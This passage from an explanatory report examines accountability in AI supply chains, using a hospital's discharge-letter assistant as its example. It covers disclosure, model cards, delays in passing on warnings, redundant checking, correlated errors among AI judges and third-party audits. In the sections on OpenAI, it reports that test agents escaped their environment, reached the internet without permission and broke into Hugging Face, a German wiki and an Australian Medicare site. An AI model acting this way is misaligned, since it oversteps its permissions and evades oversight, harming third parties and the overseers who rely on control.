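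The last two averages are not directly comparable. For 2025, the researchers changed the indicators for the first time. They added new topics, required more useful information for each point, and looked more closely at the companies as well as their models. Four of the 13 companies they scored were also new to the index and did badly, with DeepSeek getting 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 50, so they account for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

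The researchers also changed how they got their information. In 2024, 74% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, but in 2025 only 30% did. For six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers had to collect the information themselves, and they used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They may still have overlooked things that a company would have pointed out.

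Some of the fall is probably real. Under the same new indicators, IBM and Writer raised their scores significantly, while Meta dropped 29 points and Mistral 37. Stricter scoring alone wouldn't explain such different results unless it suited some companies much better than others. Six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and components.

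None of this shows what customers know. Epic said its customers could see the full formula for its sepsis model, but it kept its discharge tool's instructions secret even from the hospital testing it. So when information about a tool isn't public, customers may be well informed or may know as little as everyone else.

Stanford CRFM found a hint that buyers influence how open companies are. The four companies that sell only to other businesses were much more open than those that sell partly or wholly to consumers, and averaged about five times as many points for openness about how they made their models. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions, and a company that has already answered them in private loses little by publishing the answers. But with only four companies in the group, a single high score could account for much of the gap.

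### Model cards and the people who adapt open models

A vendor that downloads an open model gets the whole model and can test it as much as it likes, but it may have no contract with the developer and no one there to ask. Its main source of information is often the model card, a document that describes the model's abilities and limits.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card. About 75% had some safety-specific information, and 21% had an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not tend to have better safety documentation.

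The researchers measured safety coverage partly by searching for keywords. The word "capabilities" alone was enough to put a card in both the category for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the one for information security. The 256 cards in the first category must include some that only describe what the model is good at, so the counts probably overstate how well the cards cover safety.

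They have two main complaints about the cards. Many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer tested or under which conditions the model failed, so a vendor can't repeat the test. Cards also rarely disclose how other models shaped this one. A developer may train its model on text generated by another company's model, or use that model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other's behavior, including when it refuses a request, and the vendor can't tell where that behavior came from.

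Chae and colleagues propose a separate "safety card" with this history, the training steps meant to make the model safe, how the model behaved when people tried to misuse it, and known failures and gaps in testing. The developer would list its assumptions about deployment on the card, much as the supplier of a brake chip does. It would also state that the results apply only to that release and urge anyone who fine-tunes the model to test it again.

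For a vendor that adapts a model to write Dutch discharge letters, the list of failures and untested areas would probably be the most useful part of the card. An entry such as "We did not test languages other than English" would give the vendor a reason to test the model in Dutch. The proposal gives more space to the model's ancestry, but that is less useful, because the vendor can't learn how often the new model invents a drug from knowing which model wrote its training text. The card also has a field for whether anyone evaluated the model on medical harms, which would help the vendor decide where to start testing but wouldn't show how often the model makes such errors.

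Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers might describe their models too favorably, or fill in the cards just to look safe. They suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. A card can also get separated from its model, or go out of date, as people adapt the model and republish it.

The law gives these vendors the least help. The EU's AI Act requires model developers to give information to companies that build on their models, but it generally exempts models under a free and open-source license. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. So a vendor that pays for a closed model may have a right to documents that it couldn't demand for a small open one.

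### Warnings inside OpenAI

A party may also have a warning but not act on it or pass it on. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Different people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble up to six weeks earlier.

In late May, one internal team noticed an agent posting on an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) adds that an outage on the board set off a security incident on July 5. The break-in at Hugging Face came on July 11, and OpenAI took about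 another week to work out what was happening.

The staff on call in June may not have heard about the May observation, in which case they judged a second sign as if it were the first. If they had heard, they misjudged the sign, and more information wouldn't have helped. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The outside investigators it invited were poorly placed to find out whether the June staff knew about the May observation, because OpenAI let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13.

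At least one warning did reach executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures. The executives had the information and chose to prioritize speed, so the accountability horizon can't explain their response.

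In another incident earlier in the year, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some employees said they had known about it for weeks, but the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

All of these people worked for one developer, with common managers and no trade secrets to keep from each other. Passing a warning from a developer through a host and a vendor to a hospital is unlikely to be easier.

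### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, learned of the break-in in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages the government released to parliament.

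| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the site |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after searching billions of past test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can send Services Australia security tips; nobody notices that day |
| September 11 | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
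| September 14 | The agency's head of information security warns other technology executives |
| September 15 | The security team confirms that the weakness is real |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The warning then took nine days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI needed better monitoring to shorten the first delay and a deadline to shorten the second. The Australian government was responsible for shortening the third.

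OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. OpenAI later apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better.

Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer in this matter. The agent had come across its website, so there was no supply contract that could have named a contact or set a deadline for a warning. The hospital can ask its vendor for both. If the vendor took 29 days to pass on a known fault that put invented drugs in discharge letters, a hospital with Groningen's 1,065 discharges a week would send out about 4,400 letters in that time.

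### What to share and what to keep secret

Organizations have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A rival could copy a vendor's instructions, a developer's test questions lose their value if they end up in training data, and patients' records shouldn't go to a supplier that doesn't need them. Publishing the details of an unrepaired security weakness also helps attackers. In September, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. That is a reason to delay a public announcement, but it doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the agency that has to make the repair.

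Most of what the hospital needs for its checks would leave these secrets alone.

| What the hospital needs to know | What the supplier can still keep secret |
|---|---|
| The date of every change to the model, the host's settings or the instructions | The wording of the instructions and the model itself |
| The conditions under which a test result holds, such as typed medication lists | Most of how the supplier built the product |
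| What the supplier tested, in which languages, on how many cases, and how many failed | The test questions |
| Known faults that could affect its letters, and whom to call about them | Other customers' names and data, and how to exploit a security weakness |

The hospital could detect changes to the hidden instructions without reading them if the vendor gave it a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone edits even a comma. When the code changed, the pharmacist would rerun the 300 records. The hospital would still have to trust that the vendor had calculated the code from the instructions actually in use, though an auditor could check that confidentially.

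Finding the cause of a fault may require seeing more. If the vendor's wording makes the assistant make up drugs that don't exist, someone has to read that wording, but one of the vendor's own engineers can do it, provided the vendor has agreed to investigate and report back.

To find out whether organizations can already see enough to do their checks, researchers would have to examine the information they share privately. They could take 50 products, list the facts that each important check depends on, and read the contracts and notices under a promise of confidentiality. They could then calculate the share of checks for which the organization doing the check had all the facts it needed, which can't be calculated from either index.

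A hospital could learn something similar from two drills. In the first, the vendor would agree to make one harmless change to a test copy of the assistant sometime in the next three months, without telling the people who normally handle updates that it was an exercise. The hospital would count the days until its pharmacist heard about the change. In the second, the vendor would plant a fault in one component, and the hospital would time how long its staff and suppliers took to trace it. If the notice arrived within a day but nobody could find the fault for a month, the hospital would know to focus its next negotiation on change records and help with repairs instead of faster announcements.

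## Do more checkers catch more failures?

If the vendor, the hospital and an auditor can all see the information they need, they can all check the same letters. Three checkers should catch more wrong drug names than one, and could catch nearly all of them. The result depends on whether they miss the same errors and whether each still checks properly when it knows the others are checking too.

### The arithmetic of three checks

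Suppose the discharge assistant has written 10,000 letters with a wrong drug, and each of three checkers misses 10% of such faults. If the misses are independent, a fault missed by one checker is no harder than any other for the next to catch. The first checker then misses 1,000 faults, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses ten, which is 0.1% of the original faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

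Now suppose that 5% of the faults are invisible to all three. Perhaps every checker searches for drug names from the same commercial list, which doesn't include "the usual blood thinner". Each checker still misses 10% of all faults.

1. Of the 10,000 faults, 500 are invisible and 9,500 are visible.
2. Each checker misses 1,000 faults, including the 500 invisible ones. It therefore misses 500 of the 9,500 visible faults, or 5.3%.
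3. If the checkers miss visible faults independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.053. That is between one and two of the 9,500.
4. Adding the 500 invisible faults gives about 501, or 5% of the total.

About 50 times as many faults get through as before, although each checker is just as accurate. The second checker still cuts the number of missed faults from 1,000 to 526, but the third only cuts it to 501, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot could not bring it below 500.

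This is a common-mode failure, a fault that defeats several checks at once because they share a weakness. Aircraft engines can fail this way too. A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one engine, but in 1982 a 747 near Jakarta lost all four because they had taken in ash from the same volcano. They restarted after the plane left the ash cloud.

Each checker misses 10% of faults in both cases, so testing the checkers separately would not reveal the difference. Somebody has to compare *which* faults they miss.

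### When each party hopes another will check

The arithmetic also assumes that all three do their checks. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes a game that shows why they might not. *N* parties decide simultaneously, without talking, whether to run a check. Whoever runs one gives up *c*. Every party gains *b*, which is more than *c*, if at least one party checks, and nothing otherwise.

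For example, a test might cost €10,000 and be worth €50,000 to each party. A party that expects another to test would rather save its money, while a party that expects nobody else to test would rather pay. It would be stable for one party to test and the rest to skip, but identical parties that can't talk have no way to settle which one. The solution that treats them all alike is for each to skip at random with some probability *q*:

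1. A party that checks gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. A party that skips gets *b* unless all the others skip too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N* − 1). Its average gain is *b* − *b* × *q*^(*N* − 1).
3. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, or everyone would switch to the better one. So *q*^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, which means that *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).
4. The chance that all *N* parties skip is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

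When *c*/*b* is 0.2 and there are two parties, each skips the check 20% of the time, and nobody checks 4% of the time. With five parties, each skips 67% of the time, and nobody checks about 13% of the time. In very large groups, the chance that nobody checks approaches 20%.

The five parties also run more tests than they need, 1.7 on average, yet they leave the product untested more than one time in eight. Each gains €40,000 on average, the same as if it had paid for the test itself. If they agreed on one tester and split the bill, each would pay €2,000 and gain €48,000.

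Experiments support only part of this. People volunteer less in larger groups, but the groups as a whole have not clearly failed more often. *Let George Do It* adds that many large groups have overcome such problems. The 13% is therefore best read as an illustration of the incentive, not as a forecast for a chain of five companies.

AI supply chains also break most of the game's assumptions.

| Assumption | In the hospital's chain | Likely effect |
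|---|---|---|
| The parties can't talk or make agreements | The hospital and the vendor have a contract | They can name a tester |
| A check costs everyone the same | The hospital already has the records; the developer would have to obtain them | The others may expect the hospital to test |
| Everyone gains equally | A vendor that can't pay damages has less to lose | The vendor is less likely to test |
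| Any one check is enough | A test of the model doesn't cover the finished product | One party may test the wrong thing while the others relax |
| Everyone knows who the others are | The hospital may not know every supplier | Nobody can tell whether another party is likely to check |

The first two differences mostly help, but the last two can make things worse than in the game. A contract that names one party for each test removes the guessing about who will run it, much as Thompson's named overseers would. But the contract has to name the test precisely. Otherwise, the vendor and the developer could each truthfully report that they had "tested for invented drugs" when neither had used the hospital's records.

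### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy, using spare parts or extra people as backup, can backfire.

One problem is common-mode failure, in which an added component brings in a fault that takes down everything else. A second aircraft engine is a spare, but it can also catch fire. A new guard may secretly work for the attackers. If a hospital gives an extra auditor copies of patients' records, there is one more place from which those records can leak.

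Adding checkers can also lead to shirking, when people do less because they believe others will do the job. The design researcher Donald Norman gives an example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. But if they all relied on the same wrong drawing, they could have missed the fault however hard they looked.

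*Productivity Loss in Performance Groups* (Shepperd, 1993) reviews research on people who pool their efforts. It attributes slacking to a lack of motivation, which arises when people see no value in contributing, see no link between their effort and a good result, or find the effort too burdensome. A pharmacist who has reported the same fault three times without seeing it fixed might well stop looking for it, even if no one else is checking.

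Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Norman's example is that people drive faster once cars have seat belts. Because the vendor has added a filter, a hospital might let doctors sign the assistant's drafts after a quick glance, or start using the assistant in intensive care. Patients could then be worse off even if the filter works perfectly.

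Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards affect one another's work, and added that hurried hiring could lower standards and long hours could tire the guards. But he showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how fast shirking grows. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If guards succeed or fail independently, these are the chances that at least one succeeds:

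| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With subtraction, two guards work best and six are useless, whereas every guard up to the sixth helps with multiplication by 0.95. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. This is only modest support, since the managers have rarely seen their guards face a real attack.

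Extra guards may even make one another more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. Bunn wanted to settle the question with data from mock attacks designed by teams independent of the guard force.

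Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a system in which managers keep hiring guards until they think security is good enough. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Infiltrators made the policy backfire, as security rose at first and then fell. Shirking alone made the policy wasteful, and when there were also infiltrators, it worsened the damage they did. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators.

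The shirking result in the conference version of Ghaffarzadegan's paper assumes that guards are 70% as effective as normal when the force is 20% larger than necessary, and 55% as effective when it is twice as large as necessary. If ten guards are needed, 12 do less than ten would, and it takes 18 to do the work of ten. Managers with enough money can keep hiring until they reach that point, which is why shirking did not backfire by itself. A hospital that could afford only one extra checker might end up with less checking than before.

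Security recovered in the simulation when managers increased both the number of guards and their own capacity to supervise them. Doing both is sensible, but the simulation works out the consequences of Sagan's ideas and doesn't measure how strongly real people shirk. There is better evidence on that from hospitals.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

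Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses were not supposed to tell each other details of the medicine before or during these checks, but they nearly always did.

| Type of check where policy required an independent one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: each nurse checks without hearing the other's answer | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed: one nurse tells the other something about what to expect | 3,296 | 92.5% |
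| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Double checking still had no significant benefit after adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check.

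Double checks did seem to help when they were optional. Nurses asked for one on 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 with a second check and 37 per 100 without. They may have asked when they had a particular doubt, which would give the second nurse something specific to look for. The checks weren't assigned at random, so the lower error rate could also reflect more careful nurses asking for them more often.

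Thirty-six independent checks were far too few to show whether independence makes checking more effective. In the wider literature, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, rated only three as good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized trial published in March 2026, tested independent checks directly. Researchers planted errors in simulated medication rounds with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs and used both single and independent double checking, in random order.

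| Nurses | Errors caught by a single check | Errors caught by an independent double check | What two fully independent checks would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |

The last column is simple arithmetic. If one nurse misses 34% of errors, two nurses checking independently should both miss about 11%. The actual pairs missed 22%, so the second nurse caught about a third of the errors the first had missed, instead of the expected two-thirds.

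Pairs of experienced nurses caught nearly as many errors as two fully independent checkers would, while newer nurses had no detectable benefit from a partner. The same newer nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as the first checker of a pair, which is fairly direct evidence of shirking. Some of the shortfall from independence may also have come from errors that are hard for any nurse to spot. A double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. Nurses in a simulation know that somebody is watching them, so the difference on a busy ward could be smaller or larger.

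Few double checks remain independent in practice. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse make independent checks harder. Nurses also skip checks that seem unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, though the evaluations were limited.

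A signature can hide these problems. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes how nurses came to use primed checks to satisfy a rule that two of them must sign. One nurse saw no reason to repeat a check on an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is fair for a familiar medicine but weak for software, because a supplier can change it between checks.

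An auditor who starts from the vendor's test cases and expected answers is much like a primed nurse. A hospital pharmacist could stay independent by listing the drugs in the patient's record before reading the draft, and choosing the sample without the vendor's help. The pharmacist's signature alone would not show whether they had taken either step.

### Do AI judges share blind spots?

Hospitals may want to save the pharmacist's time by having other language models check the letters. Developers already use models as "judges" to grade other models' answers, sometimes in panels that vote. A panel can check letters when no nurse is free, but its members may have learned the same mistakes.

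*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

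When one model grades another, the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves. An AI judge could approve a drug that the discharge assistant invented, for the same reason that the assistant invented it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much information a panel loses when its judges make the same errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, they carry about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Here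 *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges carried about as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. People disagree about many of the sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Kohli tried to allow for difficult items, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall.

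The other two measurements of this kind come from different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
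| *SynthAVE*: varied models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using judges from three different companies did little to make their errors independent. GPT, Claude and Grok were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors tended to fall on the same questions. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family gave more independence than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

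A more independent panel isn't always more accurate, though. On that set of questions, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, while that of the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, because its weaker members also had votes. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members despite being worth only 2.6 judges. A correlated panel can still be useful, but its unanimous agreement deserves much less confidence than the number of votes suggests.

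Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two "decision models" with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgments. Decision models choose from a fixed list of answers and give probabilities without writing any text. When one of them, Jev, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 87%.

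The Decider is also an adapted language model, so it is less independent of the other models than its output suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that human raters may have followed unstated conventions, so some shared "errors" may come from the labels. Still, having an ordinary model decide the uncertain cases raised the best single judge's accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

None of these judges compared a discharge letter with a patient's record. That task has a more definite answer than most of theirs, and models may make fewer shared mistakes on it. But the results are still a good reason not to assume a second model will catch what the first missed.

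### How to tell whether another checker is worth having

The relevant measure of a new checker is the share it catches of the faults that the existing checks missed. Its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to this share.

Suppose the hospital already has the drug-name filter and wants to add either an AI judge or a pharmacist. Somebody independent of both plants one error in each of 400 letters, such as a misspelled brand name, an allergy written up as a prescription, or "the usual blood thinner" for a patient who takes none. Each checker examines all 400 letters, mixed in with correct ones, without seeing any other checker's results. The filter misses 40. The results might look like this:

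| Possible addition | Faults caught out of all 400 | Faults caught out of the 40 that the filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 360 | 8 |
| Pharmacist | 340 | 30 |

The AI judge is more accurate overall, but most of the faults it catches are ones the filter already catches. Adding the pharmacist would leave ten faults uncaught, while adding the AI judge would leave 32. The hospital would also have to consider false alarms and costs. If the AI judge costs almost nothing to run, catching eight extra faults may still justify using it, as long as nobody cuts the pharmacist's hours because of the judge's 90% score.

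To measure shirking, the hospital could repeat the exercise with new letters, telling the pharmacist in one round that nobody else will check them and in the next that two others will. If the pharmacist's catch rate drops in the second round, the hospital would probably do better to give each checker a separate job, with the pharmacist responsible for allergies and the vendor for drug names. An auditor paid by the vendor may look less hard for other reasons, which this exercise wouldn't measure.

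People can only plant faults of kinds they have thought of. To find a blind spot that every checker shares, the hospital needs to examine the real errors that family doctors and patients report later, since those got past every check. If 20 of 25 such errors came from scanned medication lists, typing up the lists would help much more than adding a fourth checker to read the same scans.

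## Are audits accurate, and are their findings acted on?

A family doctor's complaint about a wrong drug can't show whether an outside auditor overlooked the error, left it out of the report, or reported it to a vendor that did nothing. To find out, someone has to check the auditor's work and follow what happens to the findings. Researchers in India did both for pollution audits in a randomized trial.

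### Back-checking pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The formal safeguards are that an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its certification for filing false reports.

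Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, and they chose about half at random for new rules, which lasted two years:

- **Assignment.** The researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
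- **Payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

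The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, purely for research. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of the plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

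Some auditors probably didn't take the readings. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement can't have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

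### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations.

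The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which still tended to exceed the limits afterward.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to a very dirty plant than to one slightly over the limit.

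The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them made the auditors more honest. The changes may also depend on one another. Auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their auditors instead of having them randomly assigned.

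There is some separate evidence that the bonuses had an effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. But this compares one year with another, and something else may have changed at the same time.

### What a back-check could do for AI audits

AI developers still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about their models, were internal. Developers also fund some of the outside evaluators that help assess their models. The results may still be accurate, but checking them may require repeating the tests. Gujarat's regulator couldn't have known how wrong its audits were without repeating the measurements.

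Back-checking would be fairly easy for the hospital's discharge letters. Suppose an auditor reads 300 letters and reports no invented drugs, and a second pharmacist rereads a random 60. If the auditor missed or concealed 15 letters with invented drugs, the pharmacist has about a 97% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the auditor missed or concealed only three, the chance is about 49%. To catch an occasional miss, the hospital would therefore need to reread more letters or keep checking the same auditor over several audits.

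This works because the record shows whether a drug name is right. It wouldn't work as well for a judgment like METR's about the risk from Anthropic's models, since a second auditor has no correct answer to compare it with. Another expert could examine the same evidence, but a disagreement wouldn't by itself show that either was careless.

### New York's missing hiring audits

The Gujarat audits also didn't cover every plant. Roughly 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year, even though they could be closed for it, and the researchers suspect that some especially dirty plants were among them. Coverage was a much larger problem in New York City when it required audits of hiring software.

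New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool. Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" for each group by sex and race. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law doesn't require any particular result.

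For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers about anything they had missed. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

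The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law can therefore apply to one employer and not to another with identical software, because their recruiters use its scores differently. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

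If the students found no audit for an employer, it may also be that the employer doesn't use such software, is waiting for an auditor, or posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. The researchers therefore call the result "null compliance". Outsiders can count the posted audits they find, but they can't tell how many other employers should have posted one.

Some employers apparently paid for an audit and did not publish it. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), described clients who had declined to post audits of tools that the law covered. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, and the researchers could not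 find out why.

A lawyer might well advise an employer to keep a bad audit result private, because a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for an applicant in a discrimination case. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, and the researchers point out that such a case could cost much more.

### What the posted audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in reports from 31 organizations. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, so many organizations did publish unfavorable numbers. However, those numbers did not necessarily describe the employer's own hiring.

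The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, even though employers set different cutoffs for who advances. Epic's sepsis model had a similar problem, because the right cutoff at one hospital was wrong at another. When there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data instead. In some audits, a random number generator produced the test applicants' scores, so the results don't measure how the tool treats people.

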